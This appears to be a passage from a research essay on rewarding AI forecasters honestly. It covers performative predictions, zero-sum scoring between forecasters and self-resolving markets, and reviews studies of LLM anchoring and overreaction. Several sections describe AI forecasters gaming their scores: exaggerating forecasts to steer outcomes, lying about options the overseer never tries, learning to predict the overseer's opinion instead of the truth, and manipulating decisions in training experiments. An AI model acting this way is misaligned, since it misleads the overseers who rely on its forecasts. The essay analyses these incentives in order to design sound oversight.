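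Other assumptions make the problem easier than it would be in practice. The AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and the evaluator has an accurate model of the world even when it can't see the answer. The first theorem also assumes that the AI's answer affects nothing except its reward. The theorems are about single best guesses, but the same ambiguity applies to probabilities. If the evaluator was right about every patch in training, an AI that forecasts whether patches work gets the same score as one that forecasts the evaluator's verdicts.

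The result is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests, but it still means that good performance on questions the overseer can check isn't enough to show that the AI will be honest on questions the overseer can't check. Friedl and colleagues leave open whether developers could do better by examining the AI's internal workings, which would let them reward something other than behaviour.

Forecasting helps the overseer somewhat, because the overseer can later learn many answers that it couldn't have judged when the AI made its forecast. Suppose the overseer gives a shipment a 70% chance of arriving and it doesn't arrive. An AI that predicted the overseer's opinion gets a worse score than one that correctly doubted the shipment would arrive. Training on many such cases favours forecasting outcomes over forecasting the overseer's opinion. It doesn't rule out an AI that predicts what the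 delivery records will show, and such an AI would be wrong about whether a shipment arrived if a courier falsified the records.

Of the four answers, rewarding an AI for changing the overseer's mind is the most exposed to this channel, because the reward depends on the overseer's opinion. Hubinger's predictor is a human simulator by design. The other answers have the problem only when the overseer's judgement is used in place of the outcome. Freezing the reference model doesn't remove it, because the AI can learn that model's habits too. Even when outcomes determine the score, a frozen forecast becomes less independent as the AI learns to guess what the overseer thinks.

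### Forecasts that change the outcome

A performative prediction changes the probability of the event it is about. *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* gives two examples of the harm this can do. A prediction that someone is at high risk of unemployment can help make itself true. A prediction that a pneumonia patient is at low risk can become false by misleading the staff who decide who needs care first.

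Suppose an AI forecasts whether a crowdfunding campaign will reach its target, and a higher forecast attracts more backers. If the AI reports p, the probability of success becomes

f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p

A report is self-consistent if it equals the probability that results from making it. Here the only such report is 60%, because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. But the expected Brier loss is

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)) = 0.3 − 0.1p

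which keeps falling as p rises. Reporting 60% gives an expected loss of 0.24, and reporting 100% gives 0.20. The AI therefore does best to say that success is certain, even though it knows that the probability will then be only 80%. It accepts a penalty of 0.04 for the inaccurate report because making the event more predictable reduces the other term by 0.08.

The logarithmic score doesn't make honest reporting optimal either. Under that score, the AI does best to report about 82%, which makes the true probability about 71%.

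The size of the error depends on how much influence the AI has. In each row below, the self-consistent report is 60%, and the first column shows how much the event's probability rises for each percentage point added to the forecast.

| Influence | Best report under the Brier score | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 63% | 61% |
| 0.4 | 80% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 80% |

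When the best report is strictly between 0 and 1, calculus gives its error as

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − ½)

where f′(p) is the influence. The AI exaggerates in whichever direction takes it further from 50%, and the error disappears only if it has no influence at that point or its best report is exactly 50%.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases with exactly one self-consistent report in which a different report has a higher expected score. They also show that if the report's influence on the outcome varies smoothly and follows no special pattern, a report with the highest expected score that gives every outcome a nonzero probability is almost never self-consistent.

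For yes-or-no questions, an overseer who knows a limit on the AI's influence can choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as the overseer likes. But Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any such rule must penalize the same error vastly more at some probabilities than at others. In the rule they construct, a small error near two thirds is penalized vastly more than the same error near one half, so an AI trained on it may learn to forecast well only where the penalties are large. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

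They also simulated 948 randomly generated cases with five outcomes. The average straight-line distance between the best report under the quadratic score and the resulting probabilities was 0.10. These were toy cases with simple linear influence, so the figure is only a rough guide to how large the errors might be elsewhere.

Whether an AI learns to exploit its influence depends on how the overseer trains it. Suppose the training program records how often events happen after the AI's current forecast, treats that frequency as fixed, and moves the forecast to match. In the crowdfunding example, a forecast that starts at 20% moves to 40%, then 50%, then 55%, and approaches 60%. The program never rewards the AI for making the event more predictable. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several training methods of this kind lead to self-consistent forecasts under suitable conditions, as do prediction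 markets in which each trader has little weight.

A self-consistent forecast can still do harm. In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank-run example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. Under the same step-by-step updating, a forecast that starts at 55% falls to 10%, and one that starts at 65% rises to 90%. The expected Brier loss is 0.09 at both end points, so the score can't be used to tell a bank that will probably survive from one that will probably fail.

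Training on recorded outcomes may not be enough either. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2025) points out that an AI might choose forecasts by searching for the highest expected score, or that developers might keep whichever AIs score best. An AI trained only on historical data might still pursue accuracy in situations where its forecasts influence outcomes. Hubinger's myopia requirement wouldn't help here, because the forecast affects the score for the same step.

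An AI's influence over what it is scored against most directly weakens scoring of the final belief, because the overseer acts on that forecast. A frozen forecast is safe if the overseer keeps it sealed until the outcome is known, but then the overseer can't use it to make a decision. Rewards for improvement are safe on questions whose answers were settled before training began. On open questions, an AI could earn the reward by making its favoured answer come true. Rewarding an AI for changing the overseer's mind means rewarding it for influencing the standard used to score it.

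### Making forecasters compete

When a forecast changes the outcome by changing someone's decision, the overseer can ask for a separate forecast for each possible decision. Hudson's example is an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast chance of dying is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. A single forecast scores best at exactly 70%, the closest the AI can get to 90% without triggering the care that would save most of these patients.

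Asking for both forecasts removes that problem but lets the AI improve its expected score by lying about one of them. If the AI honestly forecasts 90% without extra care and 20% with it, the hospital provides the care, and the AI's expected Brier loss is 0.16. If the AI instead falsely forecasts 95% with extra care, the hospital withholds it, and the AI's expected loss on its honest 90% forecast is 0.09. Nobody discovers the lie, because the hospital never tries the option that the AI lied about.

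Subtracting a fixed baseline doesn't remove the incentive to lie. Suppose the overseer scores the AI relative to an estimate of 50% for both options, which has a Brier loss of 0.25 whatever happens. The AI then expects a relative score of 0.09 for honesty and 0.16 for the lie.

Hudson proposes using two or more AIs and giving each one its own score minus the average score of the others, the same subtraction used in Witkowski and colleagues' contest. If all the AIs know the true probabilities and report them, each gets a relative score of zero, whichever option the hospital chooses. The subtraction then also keeps an AI from gaining by making the outcome more predictable, because that raises all their scores equally.

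The overseer's decision rule must also let one honest AI correct the others' lies. For example, the overseer can judge each option by the most favourable forecast any AI gives it. If both AIs forecast a 95% risk with extra care, either can switch to an honest 20%. The hospital then provides the care, and the AI that switched scores about 0.56 better than its competitor. If an AI instead makes a bad option look good and the hospital chooses it, an honest competitor scores better once the outcome is known.

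Hudson proves that, in every equilibrium, the overseer chooses the option it would have preferred if it had known the true probabilities, and the AIs forecast honestly for that option. Among rules that treat all actions, outcomes and agents alike, only this kind of zero-sum score can achieve this. The AIs have a weaker reason to be honest about options the overseer rejects. An overseer who also needs those forecasts can choose at random among the options it finds acceptable and never risk one that looks terrible.

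The same subtraction fixes the crowdfunding example. Suppose one AI publishes a forecast p, and a second AI with the same information sees p and submits a sealed forecast. The second AI does best to report f(p). The first AI's expected relative score is −(p − f(p))², which is zero at 60% and −0.04 at 100%, so the first AI does best to report 60%.

Hudson tested the idea in a simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately rewarded models for influencing the decision. Models trained in the ordinary way became very accurate about the actions they steered the decision-maker towards. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, both the models' overall accuracy and the decision-maker's results kept improving.

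In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate the decision. Zero-sum training between two slightly different versions of a model removed more of this behaviour, and did so faster, than training that stopped rewarding influence. Zero-sum training against an exact copy worked about as well as removing the reward for influence.

These results support the theory in a setting built to match it, but they don't show what happens when the AIs have private information. The theorems assume that every AI knows the true probabilities. Suppose that in the hospital example, one AI knows them, the other knows nothing and forecasts 50% for both options, and the overseer averages their forecasts. The ignorant AI then acts as a fixed baseline. If the informed AI falsely forecasts 95% for the option with extra care, the averages are 72.5% with the care and 70% without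 it, so the hospital withholds the care and the informed AI again scores better by lying.

Hudson lists this as an open problem and regards it as less serious when both forecasts come from the same model. The experiments made the forecasts differ by randomly switching off parts of a model, which isn't the same as giving two AIs different evidence.

### Paying agents by a later agent's report

Competition between forecasters still requires an outcome. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market for questions that nobody can check. Agents report one at a time, and each sees all the earlier reports. After every report, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The final agent's report then takes the place of the outcome in Hanson's market scoring rule. If an agent moves the estimate from m to q and the final report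 is r, it receives

r·log(q/m) + (1 − r)·log((1 − q)/(1 − m))

The last few agents receive a flat fee instead, because the final report comes too soon after theirs.

An agent can influence the standard it is scored against here, because the final agent learns from that agent's report. Suppose the estimate is 50% and the first agent believes 60%. If the final agent copies whatever the first agent reports, the first agent earns 0.02 for saying 60% and 0.64 for saying 99%, because two certain reports that agree earn more than two uncertain ones.

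Hiding the report from the final agent creates the opposite problem. Suppose both agents start from 50%, and each receives an independent signal that is right 70% of the time. After a positive signal, the first agent believes 70%, but it expects the final agent's belief to average only about 53%, because the final agent may have received a negative signal. The first agent therefore does best to report about 53%.

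Srinivasan and colleagues solve both problems by ensuring that the final agent has enough other evidence. If the final agent sees an honest report and updates correctly, the first agent expects the final belief to equal its own on average. If the first agent exaggerates, the other evidence tends to undo the effect.

For example, suppose an agent's evidence might support either 60% or 90%, and the final agent believes whichever figure the first agent reports. The first agent starts from an estimate of 50% and comes to believe 60%. An honest report scores 0.020 on average. The table shows the score the first agent expects from claiming 90% when each additional signal the final agent has is independently right 70% of the time.

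| Additional signals | Expected payment for claiming 90% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.368 |
| 1 | 0.326 |
| 5 | 0.127 |
| 7 | 0.048 |
| 8 | 0.015 |

With seven additional signals, the exaggeration still pays. With eight, honesty pays more.

In general, the number required depends mainly on how informative the signals are. Weak signals take longer to outweigh a false report. The number also rises when an agent could hold two very similar beliefs, because reporting one instead of the other lowers its score only slightly.

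Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, with enough later signals, each agent strictly prefers honesty if it expects the others to be honest and to believe earlier reports. The proof requires agents that reason perfectly, are indifferent to risk and share a prior that they all know. Every signal must carry a minimum amount of information, and none can be close to conclusive. The signals must also be independent given the true answer, which rules out cases such as the library versions, where two pieces of evidence are informative only in combination.

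Agents could also coordinate on a useless pattern, such as all repeating the starting estimate. They would then earn nothing from the market, which is less than they would earn by being honest. In theory, honesty is a stable pattern, but agents aren't guaranteed to settle on it. Srinivasan and colleagues leave empirical tests to future work.

Independent signals are the hardest requirement to meet with language models. If the agents are copies of one model, or learned the same mistake from similar training data, adding more of them doesn't bring the final report closer to the truth. An agent that knows the others will make that mistake scores best by making it too, since the market rewards agreement with the final report. An overseer could put agents with different evidence, or people it trusts, at the end of the market. It can also check the accuracy of the market's final reports on questions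 whose answers eventually become known.

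## Whether language models anchor or give way too easily

Whether to score a frozen forecast or a final belief depends partly on how models revise their beliefs. If a model sticks to what it has already said, asking it for an early forecast will make its later ones worse, as writing down an estimate did for Falk and Zimmermann's human participants. If it gives way whenever someone disagrees, a belief it states after seeing the overseer's estimate may add little to that estimate.

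### Testing updates without the right answer

An overseer can partly test how a model updates even on questions that nobody can answer yet. Suppose an AI gives a software patch a 60% chance of working, and a test result will move it to 90% or 30% with equal probability. The average of those two figures is 60%. If the AI expected to end up at 70% on average, it would already have a reason to say 70%. A rational agent's expected posterior therefore equals its prior:

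E[posterior | prior = p] = p

Probability theorists call a sequence with this property a martingale. A rational agent can expect to change its mind but can't predict the direction, so over many questions its priors shouldn't predict whether its beliefs will rise or fall.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn this property into a regression:

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × prior + error

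The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score, and for a rational agent it should be zero. A positive slope means high beliefs tend to rise further and low beliefs to fall further, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. A negative slope means beliefs tend to drift back towards the middle, as they would if earlier evidence had moved them too far.

Suppose the test result should move the AI to 90% or 30%, but the AI overshoots to 99% or 21% and corrects itself a step later. The 99% then falls by 9 points, or the 21% rises by 9, so the slope for the later step is −18/78, or −0.23. If the AI instead goes only halfway at first, to 75% or 45%, and moves the rest of the way a step later, the slope is +1.

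However, a positive slope doesn't show whether the earlier or later belief was wrong. Suppose 75% and 45% were the right beliefs, and the AI then reasoned its way from 75% to 90%, or from 45% to 30%, without new evidence. The slope would again be +1, but the later beliefs would be worse. The overseer needs outcomes to tell these cases apart.

A slope of zero doesn't show that the updates were the right size, either. An AI that moves only halfway to 75% or 45% and stays there still has an average belief of 60%, so it passes the test. An AI that never changes its mind also passes. The test can therefore miss anchoring, which means staying closer to an earlier stated belief than the new evidence warrants.

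### Reasoning without new evidence

He and colleagues tested six models on three kinds of question. The models forecast events from Metaculus, a forecasting site, and Polymarket, a prediction market. They judged opinions from ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite arguments against their views. They also decided whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews from OpenReview. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. GPT-4o read the reasoning and assigned a probability after each step.

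With step-by-step reasoning and no special instructions, the slopes were:

| Model | Forecasting | ChangeMyView | OpenReview |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.101 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.142 | 0.089 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.082 |

All of these slopes except GPT-4o's in forecasting differ significantly from zero. Each slope describes a single step of reasoning, so with a slope of 0.1, a belief of 80% rises 3 points more per step than a belief of 50%. Telling the models to be critical of their own opinions made little difference. The average slope across all the experiments was 0.072 with the instruction and 0.075 without it. Debate seemed to help more in forecasting, where none of its 18 slopes differed significantly from zero.

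In forecasting, the setups with slopes further from zero also had worse Brier losses. With step-by-step reasoning, a slope near zero went with a loss just under the 0.25 that a forecaster gets by always saying 50%. A slope of 0.04 went with a loss slightly above 0.25. This may be because the models knew very little about these questions, so any reasoning that made them more confident also made them less accurate. He et al. did not establish the same link for paper reviews and suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy a standard.

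The way they measured beliefs is a bigger concern. They instructed GPT-4o to give its own probability, as an independent observer, after each step. If a model made up its mind at once and then listed its reasons one by one, GPT-4o's probability would rise with each reason and produce a positive slope, even though the model's belief hadn't changed. Other judges, including two people, mostly agreed with GPT-4o's ratings, but they had the same task, so their agreement doesn't address this problem.

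The study compares finished models, so it can't show whether a training reward caused the slopes. DeepSeek R1 showed the least entrenchment after He and colleagues controlled for domain, technique and prompt. Its developers built it on the same base model as V3 and trained it with reinforcement learning to reason at length. This is some evidence against the idea that rewarding correct final answers always produces entrenchment, but the two models' training also differed in other ways.

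### When new data arrives

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite pattern. Five frontier models planned experiments in areas such as protein engineering and catalysis. In each round, a model chose a batch of candidates and saw how well they performed before choosing the next batch. A second model read the first model's reasoning and estimated how likely the first model thought each component was to belong to the best candidate.

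Akke and colleagues first had to correct a bias in the martingale test. If a reading of the prior is too high by chance, the next reading will usually be lower, so the belief will seem to fall back. Suppose a model's beliefs never change and have a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions, while each reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The expected slope is then

−0.1² / (0.2² + 0.1²) = −0.2

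and the model appears to overreact when it hasn't updated at all. Random errors of this kind push slopes down, so they can't explain the positive slopes that He and colleagues found.

After the correction, the slopes were still negative, whether or not the prompt included the chemical names and descriptions. A second test gave the same result. For a rational agent, the expected squared change in belief equals the expected fall in p(1 − p), the measure of uncertainty from the Brier score. For example, when the patch forecast goes from 60% to either 90% or 30%, both quantities are 0.09. The squared changes in the models' beliefs were larger than the fall in their uncertainty, especially when the first results came in.

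The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Akke and colleagues' models received new results in every round, whereas the models that He and colleagues studied reasoned without new evidence. A model could become more confident in its opinion while reasoning without new evidence and still give too much weight to the next result it sees. Akke and colleagues think their models relied too heavily on the data they were shown. They didn't vary how the models were trained, so the cause could be the reward, the rest of the training or the way the prompts presented the results.

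### Comparing models with human forecasters

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) introduces EvolveCast, a benchmark that compares how models and the Metaculus crowd revise their forecasts. It contains 1,613 pairs, each matching a yes-or-no question with a news item. Yuan and colleagues treated each new comment on a question as a sign that news might have arrived. They searched for articles from the week before the comment and kept the headline text of the one most similar to it.

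Each model made two forecasts in separate prompts, one dated before the news and one that included it. The model never saw its first forecast, so the results show only how it responded to the news, not whether it would have anchored on that forecast.

Yuan and colleagues tested three small models trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning and an ordinary counterpart of each. The table shows how often a model's stated probability moved in the same direction as the crowd's forecast, with "no change" counted as a third direction.

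| Model | Trained on R1's reasoning | Ordinary counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 25% | 24% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 35% | 26% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 34% | 22% |

Picking one of the three directions at random would match the crowd 33% of the time. The models did better when Yuan and colleagues asked them directly which way the forecast should move. The two larger R1-trained models then matched the crowd 47% and 49% of the time, so they could identify the direction more often than their probabilities showed.

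Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models' revisions were too small. They may be right, but the confidence scale could partly explain the finding. The models gave their confidence as a whole number from 1 to 10, so they couldn't express a shift of 3 percentage points, while any shift by the crowd counted as a change. The main measure of size was the squared difference between the model's shift and the crowd's, which doesn't show whether a model moved too little or too much. The paper also rescales the crowd's probabilities so that 100% becomes 73%, which makes them hard to compare with the models'.

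The crowd's shift may also be the wrong target for a model that knows less than the crowd. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) separates what a belief predicts from how much evidence stands behind it. Someone who starts with no view about a coin and sees k heads in n tosses should give the next toss a probability of heads of

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

A forecaster who starts with a uniform prior on a coin's bias will put the chance of heads on the next toss at 60% after seeing either two heads in 3 tosses or 59 heads in 98. After five more heads in a row, the first forecast should rise to 80% and the second only to 62%. A small revision is therefore evidence of anchoring only if the original belief had little evidence behind it. If the Metaculus crowd already knew most of what a headline reported, a model without that knowledge should have revised its forecast more than the crowd did.

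The coin experiments also show that the answer can depend on how the overseer measures belief. A statement about the coin changed the estimate that models gave, while a record of tosses changed the probability they assigned to the next toss. The record changed both measures only in the larger models.

Yuan and colleagues didn't compare different rewards. Training on R1's reasoning seems to have helped the two larger models, but it changed both the examples they learned from and how they reasoned before answering.

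They also tried showing the models the crowd's current forecast, which is similar to showing an AI the overseer's estimate. This did not measurably improve the models' forecasts. But Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, reports that adding the market price to the prompt made a forecasting agent substantially more accurate on market questions. Murphy used much stronger models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. It is sensible for a model to stay close to a number it is given when that number is good.

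### Agents trained to revise their forecasts

*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about trained forecasters. The paper's agent searches the web, then writes a note containing its current probabilities, its evidence and what it still needs to check. The program deletes the raw search results, and the agent continues from the note. Each note records a forecast that the agent can see and revise.

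Another model, GLM-5.2, sets the reward by grading each stretch of research on its searches, evidence, reasoning, probabilities and note-taking. An update gets full marks only if it is in proportion to the evidence, and the agent can also get full marks for leaving its forecast alone if nothing relevant has turned up. A serious fault, such as an invented fact, earns −1. This reward is not one of the four answers, because it depends on the reasons for a belief rather than on how the belief compares with an outcome or a baseline.

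Chai and colleagues chose it partly because outcomes were a poor guide to the quality of reasoning. When they checked 150 research runs by hand, runs with reasoning errors predicted the right outcome about as often as runs without them. However, the 150 runs covered only 30 questions.

They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model with two algorithms: GRPO, which Damani and colleagues also used, and PPO, which uses a second network to predict the reward. Both used the same questions and reward. The table shows the average Brier loss of the first and last forecasts in the agents' notes.

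| Questions | PPO, first note | PPO, last note | GRPO, first note | GRPO, last note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench (229) | 0.200 | 0.160 | 0.176 | 0.183 |
| FutureX (53) | 0.153 | 0.133 | 0.121 | 0.116 |
| Polymarket (126) | 0.177 | 0.147 | 0.187 | 0.153 |

Forecasts improved in five of the six comparisons. The exception was the GRPO agent on ForecastBench, whose loss got slightly worse even though its average confidence rose from 69.8% to 74.9%. On the Polymarket questions, both agents' losses improved by about 0.03, while their confidence rose by only 1.6 points. An overseer therefore can't use a rise in the AI's confidence to judge whether research helped.

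Some revisions were large. One agent wrote down a 98% chance that Airbnb's share price would reach $188 in a given week, because it had found a report of a higher price. It later noticed that this price might have come too early to count, saw that the market favoured "no", and cut its forecast to 45%. The price didn't reach $188 that week.

These results don't show that the reward taught the agents to revise well. Chai and colleagues didn't publish the model's first and last forecasts from before reinforcement learning, and it might already have improved just as much during its research. Later notes also draw on more information, sometimes including market prices, so some of the improvement may come from copying. The reward can't explain the different results on ForecastBench, because both agents had the same one. The difference could come from the algorithm or from chance variation between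 training runs.

Comparing the final forecasts gives a little evidence about the reward's effect. On Polymarket, the original model's Brier loss was 0.087 worse than the market's. Note-taking and training to imitate good research cut this gap to 0.028, and PPO, which introduced the reward, then cut it to 0.012. Most of the improvement on Polymarket therefore came before the reward was used. On ForecastBench, the earlier steps lowered the loss only from 0.198 to 0.192, and PPO then lowered it to 0.151. PPO made the original model worse on Polymarket when it trained without notes and received a single grade for each whole run. The reward's effect therefore seems to depend on how training divides up the work.

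Murphy's experiments are a cleaner test of whether keeping a visible forecast does harm, because they involve no training. The agent rewrites its probability and a summary of the evidence at each step. Murphy compared it with an otherwise similar agent that kept no written belief, using an accuracy scale on which always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. The written belief added 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash, and made no clear difference for GPT-5.4. For the two Gemini models, any harm from anchoring was evidently smaller than the benefit of the notes, although the experiment can't separate the effect of the probability from that of the evidence summary.

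### Holding on to a visible answer

Testing whether a model's earlier answer affects its later beliefs requires comparing the same model with and without that answer in view. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues made this comparison in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), mainly with Gemma 3 12B, a small open model. The model chose between two possible latitudes for a city. The experimenters measured its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two options, rather than asking it to state a number.

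In a second prompt, the model saw either its first answer or "xx" in its place. It also received advice attributed to another language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank. The model then gave its final answer.

Gemma changed its first answer in 32.5% of cases when that answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the advice disagreed with its first answer, these rates rose to 85.0% and 39.2%. When the advice was blank and the first answer was visible, Gemma never changed its answer, and its confidence was 21 points too high even though it had received no new information.

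Kumaran and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. The model wasn't just copying its earlier answer, because on an easy task of picking out the even number, it changed a visible wrong answer about three quarters of the time. The effect also remained when the prompt supplied all the facts the model needed, so it wasn't just a preference for information in the prompt over remembered facts. The effect depended on the model taking the answer to be its own. When the prompt said that the first answer came from a different model, the effect disappeared, and Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

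*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a related effect, in which models were more overconfident when the prompt presented the answers as their own than when it presented them as the user's. Models rated their confidence in each of four options, only one of which could be right, so the ratings should have added up to 100%. They added up to between 135% and 243% when the answers were presented as the user's, and between 198% and 315% when they were presented as the model's own.

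### Giving too much weight to disagreement

The same Gemma model overreacted to advice that contradicted it. When its first answer was hidden, its confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as it should have. Suppose the model is 80% confident, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. If the adviser's errors are independent, the odds fall from 4:1 to 12:7, so the model should still be 63% confident and keep its answer. A fall 2.58 times as large would take it to about 37%, and it would switch. When the advice agreed with the model, its confidence moved by roughly the right amount.

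With two options, an ideal reasoner should switch only when its confidence is below the adviser's accuracy. The next table compares that threshold with the confidence below which Gemma switched more than half the time.

| Adviser's accuracy | An ideal reasoner switches below | Gemma usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

A model that was 75% confident in its answer usually changed it when an adviser with 50% accuracy disagreed, even though such an adviser is no better than a coin toss.

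### How one model can do both

Different features of the prompt cause the two tendencies. Seeing its own answer raises the model's confidence, and seeing disagreement lowers it too far. The table shows how many percentage points Gemma's final confidence in its first answer was above or below the ideal.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | +0.1 | +21.0 |
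| Agrees | +5.1 | +9.0 |
| Disagrees | −30.0 | +8.6 |

The bottom row matters most for an overseer who shows an AI a conflicting estimate. With the first answer visible, the average error was fairly small because anchoring and overreaction partly cancelled out. Hiding the answer removed the anchoring but left the overreaction, so the model's confidence ended up much too low. An overseer who corrects only one bias can therefore make the final forecast worse. Similarly, Bui's early records prevented false reversals but also led some models to reject valid corrections.

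An overseer who wants to measure both biases should separately vary whether the AI sees its earlier answer and whether the advice agrees with that answer. The overseer also needs to tell the AI how reliable the advice is, because otherwise there is no correct update to compare the AI's with.

Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview also favoured their own visible answers. GPT-4o also gave too much weight to disagreement, but the researchers couldn't measure o1-preview's confidence. All these models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. The questions were also multiple-choice and the adviser was fictional, so the effects may differ in size when an AI argues with an overseer about evidence.

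### Is the reward to blame?

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human approval may have made models too deferential to criticism. They didn't test this, and deference doesn't fit all of their results. A model that was only deferential would also give too much weight to agreement, which Gemma barely did, and it wouldn't stick to its own answers so firmly. Models could also have learned both habits from human writing, in which people defend what they have said and back down under criticism.

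There is better evidence that a reward can make a model stop revising. When Kumar and colleagues trained a model with ordinary reinforcement learning on its second attempts at math problems, it soon stopped changing its answers. But they measured answers, not beliefs, and didn't test how the model responded to disagreement.

An experimenter could isolate the reward's effect by training three copies of one model on the same questions and evidence for the same number of steps, and leaving a fourth copy without further training. The first copy's reward would depend on a frozen forecast, the second's on its final belief and the third's on its improvement. The experimenter could then give all four copies Kumaran and colleagues' test, with their earlier answers visible or hidden and with advice that agrees or disagrees with those answers. Repeating the training several times would show whether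 differences between the copies were larger than differences between runs with the same reward.
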